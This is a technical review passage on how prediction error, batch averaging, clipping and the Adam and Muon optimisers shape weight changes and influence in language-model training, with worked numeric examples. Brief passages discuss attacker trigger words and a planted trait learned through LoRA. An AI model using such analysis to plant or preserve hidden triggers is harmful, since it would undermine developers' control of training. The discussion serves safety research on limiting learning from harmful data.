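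On the puzzles, a smaller model with 3 billion weights did 35.9% better with Advantage Reweighting than with ordinary GRPO, 38.5% better with Lopti, and 46.2% better with both. The gains on maths problems were much smaller. On one training set, the average score across the benchmarks rose from 39.0 to 40.0 with reweighting and to 39.6 with Lopti. On another, it rose from 39.8 to 41.1 with reweighting and to 40.7 with Lopti. Combining the methods did not help further. Every run used the same random seed, so differences of about one point could be due to chance. The order of Lopti's two updates also matters. When Yang and colleagues reversed it, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, and training eventually collapsed.

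Improbable tokens produced most of the change, but leaving the probable tokens out of training made the model considerably worse at the puzzles.

### Why the proportionality is only approximate

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the gradient's length should scale with the missing probability. They assume that each layer multiplies this length by a factor within fixed limits as the gradient passes back through the network, so the length at any layer lies between two multiples of the missing probability. But the limits compound across layers. If each of 28 layers can multiply the length by between 0.9 and 1.1, the total factor can be anywhere from 0.05 to 14. Under the proof, two tokens with the same missing probability could have gradients whose lengths differ by a factor of 275, so the measurement is much stronger evidence of proportionality than the proof.

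Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, prove a similar lower limit for the weights in ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L\| \ge \gamma\,(1 - p_c)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest factor by which the transposed Jacobian can change the length of a vector, and Liu and colleagues assume that it is greater than zero. This is reasonable if the output weights are trained, because the length of their gradient alone is the length of the error vector times the length of $h$. But developers often freeze those weights when they fine-tune with LoRA. The error then affects the remaining weights only through the gradient of the hidden vector, which has a few thousand entries, while the error vector has one for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian therefore turns some nonzero vectors into zero, as it almost did to the error with "mat" and "rug",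 so $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The lower limit of Yang and colleagues has the same problem at every layer below the output.

Liu and colleagues used their theorem to justify ignoring improbable tokens during fine-tuning, arguing that most of them are interchangeable wording. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ignoring these tokens raised one Qwen3 model's average benchmark score from 41.4 to 52.3, but a Llama model's only from 26.7 to 27.0. These results don't test whether the gradient follows the missing probability.

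### Gradient norms in fine-tuning and pretraining

Panigrahi and colleagues measured gradients in fine-tuning directly, as a way to choose a teacher model. They had 15 other models write solutions to maths problems and computed the gradients of small student models on those solutions, with a correction for length. The students had large gradients on solutions by Google's Gemma 2 models and learned less from them. Those solutions were accurate but apparently a poor match for the students. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes its text more random, also raised the students' gradient norm.

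The largest gradients came from solutions that the student had written itself. This is compatible with the idea that familiar text produces small gradients, because a model's own text isn't necessarily easy for it to predict. An untrained student's attempts at a maths problem can be close to random, so they keep producing large gradients, as the coin tosses did.

In pretraining, the gradient norm can rise for reasons unrelated to the data. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), a small language model of 120 million weights was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and the norm of the whole batch's gradient increased during the second half of the run. A correction to the optimiser removed most of the increase, so harder examples were not the main cause. The norm of a batch's gradient also depends on how much the gradients of its examples cancel. *Training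 Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that once the loss begins to fall more slowly in pretraining, the gradients of different tokens increasingly oppose each other.

The results so far compare different tokens or different stages of training. For harmful data, a more useful comparison keeps the answer the same and changes only the text before it. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) comes close to this with synthetic tasks in which the model sees worked demonstrations before the answer it trains on. The average gradient norm fell significantly as the number of demonstrations grew, but only on the tasks with what the paper calls "context addiction".

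## From gradient to weight change: batches, clipping and optimisers

Training software rarely applies a single example's gradient directly to the weights. It averages the gradient with those of other examples, often shrinks the average if its length exceeds a set limit, and passes the result to an optimiser, which sets how far each weight moves. With some optimisers, an example with a much smaller gradient than another can still move a weight almost as far.

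### The batch average

For a batch of $B$ examples, the gradient that training uses is

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

so each example contributes its own gradient divided by $B$. If a harmful example has a gradient of length 4 in a batch of 8, and the learning rate is 0.01, plain SGD adds 0.005 to the step on its account. Halving the gradient halves this to 0.0025. In a batch of 64, the original gradient would add only 0.0006. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, put the usual batch in large-scale training at roughly 100,000 to 10 million tokens, so a single token's share is tiny.

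The contributions can also cancel. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* measures this for each weight by comparing the sum of the examples' slopes $g_i$ with the sum of their sizes:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i g_i\right|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

If four examples give a weight slopes of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3, the slopes add up to 0.1 and their sizes add up to 1.5, so $D$ is 1 − 0.1/1.5, or about 0.93. The average slope is 0.025 and the average size is 0.375. In language models with 14 million to 472 million weights, $D$ was high from the start of training and reached its maximum around the time progress slowed.

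The same measure, applied to the changes in each token's loss, rose from 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown. The share of the changes left after cancellation therefore fell from 0.5 to 0.05, which cut the overall improvement tenfold. The average size of the changes fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.5. Training was still changing individual predictions considerably, but improving some made others worse, which the paper calls zero-sum learning.

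Some of the largest gradients come in opposed pairs. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier on small photographs and picked out the ones whose loss changed most from one step to the next. One group showed planes against a blue sky, and the opposing group showed other things against a blue sky. A step that made the network rely more on the sky lowered the loss on the planes and raised it on the other group by a similar amount. These images had much larger gradients than random ones, but later steps kept reversing the changes they caused. The same pattern appeared in text, for example between sequences where a colon precedes "the" and sequences where it precedes a new line. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the groups by eye, so although their work shows that such pairs matter, it doesn't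 establish how much of a dataset they make up.

An example still affects the update when another example in the batch cancels its gradient. If a harmful example pushes a weight up by 0.3 and an ordinary one pushes it down by 0.3, the weight stays the same, but without the harmful example it would have gone down. Under plain SGD with a fixed batch size $B$, an example changes the step by the learning rate times its gradient divided by $B$, whatever the rest of the batch contains.

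### Clipping the batch gradient

This no longer holds once developers cap the length of the batch gradient, which they commonly do to protect training from sudden spikes. If the gradient is longer than a threshold $c$, the software scales it down to length $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Clipping the batch gradient shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor, even if only one example was extreme. For example, a batch of 8 might contain seven ordinary examples whose gradients have length 0.8 and all point the same way, and one extreme example whose gradient has length 40 and is at right angles to the others. After averaging, the seven ordinary examples together contribute 0.7 and the extreme one contributes 5. The batch gradient has length 5.05, so clipping it to a threshold of 1 multiplies it by 0.198. The ordinary examples then contribute 0.14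 together, and the extreme one contributes 0.99.

Now suppose that a developer halves the extreme example's gradient to 20. Its contribution after clipping falls only from 0.99 to 0.96, while that of the ordinary examples nearly doubles, to 0.27. Lowering the error on the extreme example mostly lets the rest of the batch count for more. (Clipping each example separately before averaging would limit the extreme example itself.)

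### Adam

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, rescales the step of every weight separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of its slopes $g$ and one of their squares:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, so the method divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to correct for the low start. The corrected averages $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ then determine the new weight:

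$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Kingma and Ba suggest a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. With these values, $m$ averages over roughly the last 10 steps and $v$ over roughly the last 1,000.

If a weight's gradient is always 0.5, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 0.5, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by 0.001 per step. If every gradient is 100 times smaller, both quantities are 0.005 and the weight moves by 0.000999998, whereas SGD would move it 100 times less. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), this invariance is exact when $\epsilon$ is zero and the scaling factor for each weight stays the same throughout training, though different weights may have different factors.

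The invariance can therefore apply to harmful examples alone. Suppose that only harmful examples affect a certain weight. One appears in every tenth batch and gives the weight a slope of 0.2, and the slope is zero in all other batches. On average, $\hat m$ is 0.02 and $\hat v$ is 0.004, so $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.063 and the weight moves by about 0.32 over 1,000 steps. If the developer makes these examples easier to predict from the start, so that each slope is 0.02, then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both fall tenfold and the weight still moves by about 0.32. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the distance would drop from 0.2 to 0.02.

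Few weights in a language model respond to only one kind of example. The most likely to do so are those that represent a rare word at the model's input (its embedding), because they get a gradient only when the word occurs in the batch. An attacker's trigger word might have an embedding that hardly any other text affects. Most weights get gradients from all the text, and for these, shrinking the gradient from harmful examples reduces its effect nearly in proportion. Suppose that ordinary examples give a shared weight gradients that vary around zero with a typical size of 0.5, and harmful examples add a steady 0.05. The harmful part then moves the weight by about 0.0001 per step. If the harmful part shrinks to 0.005, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ hardly changes, because the ordinary examples dominate it, so the harmful part moves the weight by only about 0.00001 per step.

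Under SGD, a lower error generally means a smaller step. Under Adam, an example's effect depends on how its gradient compares with recent gradients and with those of other examples that affect the same weights. Making harmful examples easier to predict should therefore reduce learning most reliably when they are a small part of a varied dataset. If every example in a fine-tuning set is harmful and all the gradients shrink together, Adam restores the step to almost its original length. Even then, the harmful trait's share of the step can fall, because the ordinary wording in the responses still produces gradients. This possibility matters for the explanation of inoculation prompting that Tan and colleagues suggested.

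### Limits of the rescaling

Adam's steps shrink when the slopes approach $\epsilon$. When Glentis and colleagues pretrained a LLaMA model with 130 million weights, they found that Adam multiplied the averaged gradients by about 100 to 10,000, depending on the layer and the stage of training. At their learning rate of 0.003, this implies typical slopes between about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$, well above an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. If the smallest of these slopes became 100 times smaller, $\epsilon$ would be the larger term in the denominator, and the weight would move at about a quarter of its former speed.

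The size of a weight's step also depends on when its gradient shrinks. If the gradient has long been 0.5 and suddenly drops to 0.05, $\hat m$ adjusts within a few dozen steps, but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ still reflects the earlier gradients. Fifty steps after the drop, the step size is 11% of what it was before, much as it would be under SGD. After 5,000 steps it is back to 78%. Developers of language models often set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, as Glentis and colleagues did, and the step size then returns to 79% within 100 steps. A method that lowers the error halfway through training can therefore make the steps smaller for a while, but one that lowers it from the start doesn't have this effect, because the average contains no earlier, larger gradients.

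At the opposite extreme, an isolated example may give a weight its first non-zero slope in a long time. Kingma and Ba calculate that the weight then moves by up to 3.2 times the learning rate, more than in any ordinary step. The slope stays in $m$ for a while, so the weight keeps moving, by about 32 times the learning rate in total if no further gradient arrives. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the total is about 6 times the learning rate. Neither total depends on the size of the slope, as long as the slope is well above $\epsilon$.

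The step also depends on how consistent the slope's sign is. If a slope alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, as it might with the coin tosses, $\hat m$ stays near zero while $\sqrt{\hat v}$ stays at 0.5, so the weight barely moves. A small slope that always has the same sign can therefore move a weight further than a large one that keeps changing sign.

Finally, the optimiser multiplies the ratio $\hat m / \sqrt{\hat v}$ by the learning rate. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and then gradually lower it. Once it has fallen to a tenth of its peak, an example that produces the same ratio moves the weights a tenth as far as it would have at the peak.

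### Muon

Muon, a newer alternative to Adam for language models, rescales a whole weight matrix at once. The gradient of a matrix is a sum of terms that each connect an input pattern to an output pattern. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites the sum as a set of perpendicular directions with strengths $s_i$. Muon keeps the directions and sets every non-zero strength to 1:

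$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad O = \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

It normally applies this to a running average of recent gradients and approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

Suppose that a frequent fact and a rare fact have perpendicular directions with strengths of 0.9 and 0.01. SGD changes the matrix 90 times as much in the frequent fact's direction, whereas Muon changes it equally in both. Adam's result depends on how the facts are spread over the individual weights. If each fact has a weight to itself, Adam treats them equally as well. But if both facts use all four weights of a 2 by 2 matrix, the gradient might be

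$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.455 & 0.445 \\ 0.445 & 0.455 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four slopes are positive, so if they persist, Adam moves all four weights by the same amount. This helps the frequent fact and does nothing for the rare one, which needs the two weights on the diagonal to move one way and the other two the opposite way. Muon converts the same gradient into

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

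which contains both directions in equal strength.

Muon can therefore cancel an effect that Adam would preserve, in which a smaller prediction error leads to a smaller weight change. If a harmful example's direction is perpendicular to those of the ordinary examples, Muon rescales its strength to 1 whether it started at 0.01 or 0.001, even though all the examples share the same weights.

Random variation between batches weakens this effect. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, shows that if this noise is Gaussian and dominates the gradient late in training, Muon's average update is a scaled gradient step, so a smaller gradient again means a smaller average change. According to *Adam Improves Muon* (2026), equalising the directions may also amplify the noise.

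*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) points out that without a running average, Muon cannot move the weights in directions missing from the current batch. For balanced learning, the batch size has to be on the order of $(\ln 2)/p$, where $p$ is the frequency of the rarest task. If that task makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, this is about 6,900, the size at which a batch has an even chance of containing at least one of them.

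### Rare tokens under the three optimisers

Rare tokens provide the best evidence that these differences matter in real models. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and split the tokens into groups by frequency (*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, 2024). SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group. The gap also appeared in smaller models when every step used the whole dataset, so it can't be caused only by rare tokens being missing from some batches.

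Their simplest model assigns each class of examples its own weight, which has to reach zero. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the class's frequency $\pi$, so after $t$ steps the remaining fraction of the distance is

$$(1 - \eta\pi)^t$$

With a learning rate of 1, a class that makes up half the data has covered 99.9% of the distance after 10 steps, while a class that makes up a thousandth of the data has covered 1%. After 1,000 steps, the rarer class still has 37% to go. If each step depends only on the sign of the slope, which approximates Adam, all the classes move at the same speed regardless of their frequency.

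Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added Muon to the comparison in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All three optimisers did well on people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, SGD did worst, Adam better and Muon best.

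They also analysed a one-layer model in which every fact has its own perpendicular input and output pattern. Suppose it has 1,000 facts, and 200 of them account for 80% of the training data. Initially the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.001, so all the facts have the same error. A frequent fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one, so one step of gradient descent raises its correct answer's logit, relative to the others, 16 times as much. If the step is large enough to bring the frequent facts to a probability of 0.9, the rare ones reach only 0.0018. One step of Muon brings both groups to about 0.9. Adam can match Muon or fall far behind, depending on whether the facts overlap in individual weights, as in the 2 by 2 matrix.

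The standard version of Muon still uses Adam for a language model's token embeddings and output layer, where rare tokens are at a particular disadvantage. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) estimate that in a training run of 200 billion tokens, a token that appears 8 times per billion would have its embedding updated about 1,660 times. With the batch size in their example, the run has about 12 million steps, and a very common token gets an update in nearly all of them. In their own model with a billion weights, the embeddings of common tokens grew longer during training, while those of rare tokens got shorter.

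Glentis and colleagues found that, early in training, output-layer gradients were much larger for frequent tokens than for rare ones, and that Adam evened out the resulting updates. But they argue that SGD does badly largely because its learning rate must be kept too low to avoid unstable training. They capped the size of each layer's update and of each token's averaged gradient in the output layer, which let them raise the learning rate from 0.5 to 300 on a model with a billion weights. The validation loss fell from 3.95 to 2.60, close to Adam's 2.51. Adam's rescaling of every weight may therefore matter less than comparisons with unmodified SGD suggest, although an average loss doesn't show whether the model still learned rare tokens more slowly than frequent ones.

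The choice of optimiser can also determine whether a model picks up a planted trait. In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used LoRA to train a student model on number sequences from a teacher model. The student learned to answer in German when the prompt contained a certain name if it was trained with AdamW, but never did so with plain SGD. In another experiment, a different student trained with SGD acquired the trait but also showed it on prompts without the name. These results fit the idea that Adam amplifies small, consistent gradients, but they could also mean that the SGD learning rate was too low, the problem Glentis and colleagues identified.

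### Weight changes at zero error

With AdamW, a weight can change even when its current gradient is zero, because weight decay shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that gets no gradient loses about 10% of its value in 1,000 steps. This might explain why the embeddings of rare tokens shrink, if Jaiswal and colleagues applied weight decay to them. The effect of weight decay on validation loss can be small. In the 130-million-weight model, the best decay setting lowered Adam's loss by only about 0.5%.

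Momentum, the running average $m$, has a similar effect over a shorter period. If SGD with momentum has been moving a weight by 0.005 per step and the error then drops to zero, the next steps with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ are 0.0045, 0.0041 and so on. The weight moves another 0.045 before it stops.

Momentum also makes it hard to tell how much a particular example moved the weights. In the step where a harmful example appears, the optimiser applies only a tenth of its gradient, and the rest of that step comes from earlier batches. The optimiser applies the other nine tenths over the following steps, mixed with the gradients of later examples.

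## From one weight change to influence on the trained model

A weight change matters through its effect on the model's other predictions. For a single small step of plain SGD, the effect on another example is the product of the two examples' errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are under the model. Over a training run, the effects of many steps add up, and later examples partly undo them. An example's lasting influence can therefore be large even if its error is small by the end of training.

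### The effect of one step on another prediction

Suppose that the model takes one SGD step on a training example with input $x$. The weights change by $-\eta J(x)^\top (p - y)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $\eta$ the learning rate. At some other input $x'$, the logits then change by

$$\Delta z(x') \approx J(x')\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\, K(x', x)\,(p - y), \qquad K(x', x) = J(x')\,J(x)^\top$$

The table $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entries are large if the same weights move the logits on both inputs, so it measures how similar the inputs are from the model's point of view. Multiplying by the error vector at $x'$ gives the change in the loss there:

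$$\Delta L(x') \approx -\eta\,(p' - y')^\top K(x', x)\,(p - y)$$

This is the same as minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients.

In the last layer, $K$ is the dot product of the two hidden vectors, applied to each token separately. If both hidden vectors have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, their dot product is 60. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step on the training example with error vector (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) then changes the logits at $x'$ by 0.018, −0.012 and −0.006. If the model's probabilities there are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the first token is correct, the loss falls by 0.0144. If the second token is correct, the loss rises by 0.0156. Halving the training example's error vector would halve both effects.

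Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study fine-tuning with a version of this formula that tracks every token's log-probability at once:

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\,(p - y), \qquad A(x') = I - \mathbf{1}\,p'^\top$$

The extra factor $A$ subtracts the average logit change from each logit's change, with the average weighted by the model's current probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so only differences from the average affect the probabilities. In the example, the average is 0.0036, and the three log-probabilities change by 0.0144, −0.0156 and −0.0096. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate.

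For a whole response, the formula becomes a sum over token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, avoids this sum by looking only at the first token.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the decomposition with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one large training step on an image of a 4, the network also gave the label "4" more probability on an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed its prediction on a 0. For most of training, the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another stayed fairly stable, while the error vectors changed a great deal.

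In language models, largely unrelated contexts can still be similar in this sense. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found an average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors of different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the hidden vectors of two contexts have a positive dot product, the last layer's part of the update from training on the first context raises the trained token's logit in the second more than any other token's, whatever the second context is about. The part of $K$ from the earlier layers can distinguish contexts better.

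*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) measured the effects directly by fine-tuning on one example at a time and recording the loss on all the others. In a small image classifier, example A affected example B about as much as B affected A. The formula predicts this because a dot product is the same in either order. In Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, the effects were generally asymmetric, probably because the steps were too large for the first-order formula or because the optimiser rescaled the gradients.

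The asymmetry in Phi-3 didn't follow the logic of the sentences either. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A". Influence depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. The model did much better when Matelsky and colleagues put the same statements in the prompt instead.

### Pushing a response down

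Some training methods also lower the probability of unwanted responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one while lowering that of the rejected one. For the rejected response, the sign of the step reverses, as it does with a negative advantage in reinforcement learning, so the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities.

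Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a step of size 1 on the logits pushes the third one down. The logits change by 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second token loses more than a quarter of its probability even though the step didn't target it, and the most likely token gains everything the other two lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and propose it to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely.

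The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable. Its missing probability is then close to 1, so the error vector pushing against it has nearly the maximum length, even though the response has almost no probability left to lose. DPO multiplies its error vectors by a factor that shrinks once the model separates the two responses well, which should reduce the effect. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that for "easy negatives" this factor often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the gradient, even though the loss is small.

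The one-step argument doesn't fully explain what happens in DPO. Ren finds that the two pushes cancel the squeezing if the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same context. The explanation therefore requires the two responses to diverge, after which each push acts in a different context. In a small experiment with a 16-token vocabulary, repeated pairs of pushes did concentrate the probabilities on a few tokens.

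### Adding up the steps

An example can appear several times during training, with a different gradient each time. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, estimates its total influence on a test example by adding up the first-order effects:

$$\text{TracIn}(x, x') = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(x'; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(x; \theta_t)$$

The sum runs over the steps that used $x$. In practice, the method computes the gradients at only a few saved checkpoints. A positive total means that training on $x$ lowered the loss on $x'$.

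If the test example is the training example itself, each term is the learning rate times the squared gradient norm, and the total is the example's self-influence. Suppose an example appears three times with gradient norms of 4, 2 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. Its self-influence is 0.01 × (16 + 4 + 1), or 0.21, and the first appearance accounts for 76% of it. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence, so measuring it helps to find them. Halving an example's gradient divides its self-influence by four, but only halves its effect on other examples. A method that makes harmful examples easier to predict can therefore reduce their self-influence more than it reduces their effect on other examples.

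The loss is also a better guide to the total effect of repeated exposures than to the effect of a single one. Suppose each exposure raises the correct token's logit, relative to the others, by one minus the probability the model currently gives that token.

| Initial probability | Initial loss | First rise in the logit | Total rise after 20 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
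| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 1.00 | 13.5 |

The first exposure has almost the same effect in the last two rows, but the less probable token accumulates 44% more change because its missing probability stays close to 1 for longer. Raising a harmful token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 would barely shrink the first gradient, but it would reduce the total change over 20 exposures by about 30%.

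Each exposure adds less as the error falls. With an initial probability of 0.001, the first 10 exposures provide 84% of the total rise. Later exposures can still matter because the errors on other examples also fall.

Ren shows this on artificial data with three classes, where some points lie close to the centre of one class but have the label of another. Early in training, the network's prediction for such a point moved towards the class of its neighbours. Once the network predicted the neighbours well, their error vectors became small and no longer moved the prediction for the point. The point's own wrong label then had the most influence, so the prediction moved towards that label. A harmful example can have the same delayed effect if ordinary examples outweigh it only while their errors are large.

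### Removing an example

TracIn adds up the pushes that an example gave during training. To find out how the trained model would differ without the example, developers would have to remove it and train again, because the remaining examples adjust when one is missing. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. In the notation of Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, with $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ at the end of training and $n$ for the number of examples, removing the example changes the weights and the loss on a test example by approximately

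$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of how fast each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. When a weight has high curvature in this table, the loss rises steeply as the weight moves, so the training data keep it close to its current value. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides it by this curvature. If an example has a slope of 0.1 for each of two weights, and the curvature is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, removing the example moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first.

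An example has more lasting influence if it affects weights that few other examples constrain. An example containing an attacker's trigger phrase could do this if the phrase appears nowhere else in the training data. TracIn accounts for other examples only through their effect on the checkpoints.

In linear regression, no approximation is necessary. Let each row of the table $X$ be one example's input $x_i$, and let $e_i$ be its residual, the target minus the fitted value. The coefficients with and without example $i$ differ by exactly

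$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, e_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. If the target of example $i$ rises by 1, the fitted value at that point rises by $h_i$.

Take five points and fit a line through the origin. Four points have an input of 1 and a target of 1.5, and the fifth has an input of 4 and a target of 8.5. The best slope is 2, so the line gives 2 for the first four points and 8 for the fifth. It misses every point by 0.5, but removing a point has very different effects:

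| Point removed | Leverage | Slope without it | Change in slope | Error with the point in training | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.05 | 2.026 | 0.026 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Input 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The point with input 4 changes the slope 19 times as much as each of the others does. Its larger input accounts for a factor of 4, and the denominator $1 - h_i$ for a factor of 4.75.

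The last column, $e_i / (1 - h_i)$, is the error on each point when the line is fitted without it. A line fitted without the fifth point would miss it by 2.5. Including the point pulls the line towards it and reduces the error to 0.5, so the error is small because the point has a large influence. In a more extreme case, the fifth point has an input of 100 and a target of 200. A line fitted to the other four points would have a slope of 1.5 and miss the fifth by 50. With the fifth point included, the slope is again almost 2, and the error on that point is 0.02.

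The meaning of a low error therefore depends on when developers measure it. If the error is low before training, the model has little left to learn from the example. A low error after training is ambiguous, because the example may have been easy from the start or training may have changed the model to fit it. So if a model predicts a harmful response well after fine-tuning, that doesn't show whether training on the response was harmless.

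Influence functions can miss this effect. In the regression example, the approximate formula leaves out the factor $1/(1 - h_i)$, so it is least accurate for the points with the most leverage. It gives a change of 0.025 for an ordinary point, close to the true 0.026, but only 0.1 for the fifth point, where the true change is 0.5.

Influence functions tend to select examples that still have a high loss after training. Barshan and colleagues looked for the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images of everyday objects. The selections overlapped so much that they contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of only 0.51. Many of these images affected almost every prediction because they moved the weights so far. When Barshan and colleagues divided each example's influence by the size of its effect on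 the model, the selections contained about 26,400 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. High prediction error was a good sign that an example influenced the model broadly, but it did not reliably identify the examples that mattered for a specific prediction.

How well the regression results carry over to language models depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. If they stay close to their starting values, the Jacobian hardly changes, and the model behaves like a linear regression in which each input's features are its rates in the Jacobian. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a squared-error loss, penalizing movement away from the original weights keeps fine-tuning close to this linear case. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always stay close to it, and that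 too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse.

### How surprising words spread

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's error on an example before training predicts the example's effect on unrelated answers. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "electrician". One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They then trained a model on each text separately, including the text as one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches.

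After training on the vermilion text, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it as the ratio of the keyword's probability after training to that before, averaged over prompts on the same theme.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in its text predicted priming most reliably. The overall loss on the text was less reliable, probably because it averages the one surprising word with many ordinary ones. There was little priming when the keyword's initial probability was above about 0.001, and more priming the further the probability fell below that. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so the pattern isn't just a difference between rare and common words.

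The size of the first gradient can't explain a threshold of 0.001, because the missing probability is almost the same on both sides of it. The total change over repeated exposures is a better candidate. Suppose that 30% of the rise in the keyword's logit carries over to a related prompt. In the calculation with 20 exposures, the keyword's probability on the related prompt then grows by a factor of about 2.4 if its initial probability in the training example was 0.5, 17 if it was 0.001, and 58 if it was 0.00001. These factors apply as long as the probability on the related prompt remains small.

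Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, in which surprising texts cause more priming because memorising them takes a larger change. Priming rose together with memorisation over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, so it isn't just a general rise in the keyword's probability.

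*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that facts contradicting a model's knowledge caused significantly more priming than mundane or randomly jumbled facts. If error alone determined the spread, the jumbled facts should have caused the most priming, because they are very hard to predict. One possible reason they didn't is that the model treats a jumbled context as unlike any normal prompt, which would make the similarity factor small.

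To test whether the keyword's probability causes the priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest priming, adding intermediate ideas that led up to the keyword and made it much less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, and the models still learned the original text. Ordinary paraphrases reduced priming less. The rewritten texts also differed in content, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of probability, but it is good evidence that developers can limit how far an example's effect spreads by making the example more predictable.

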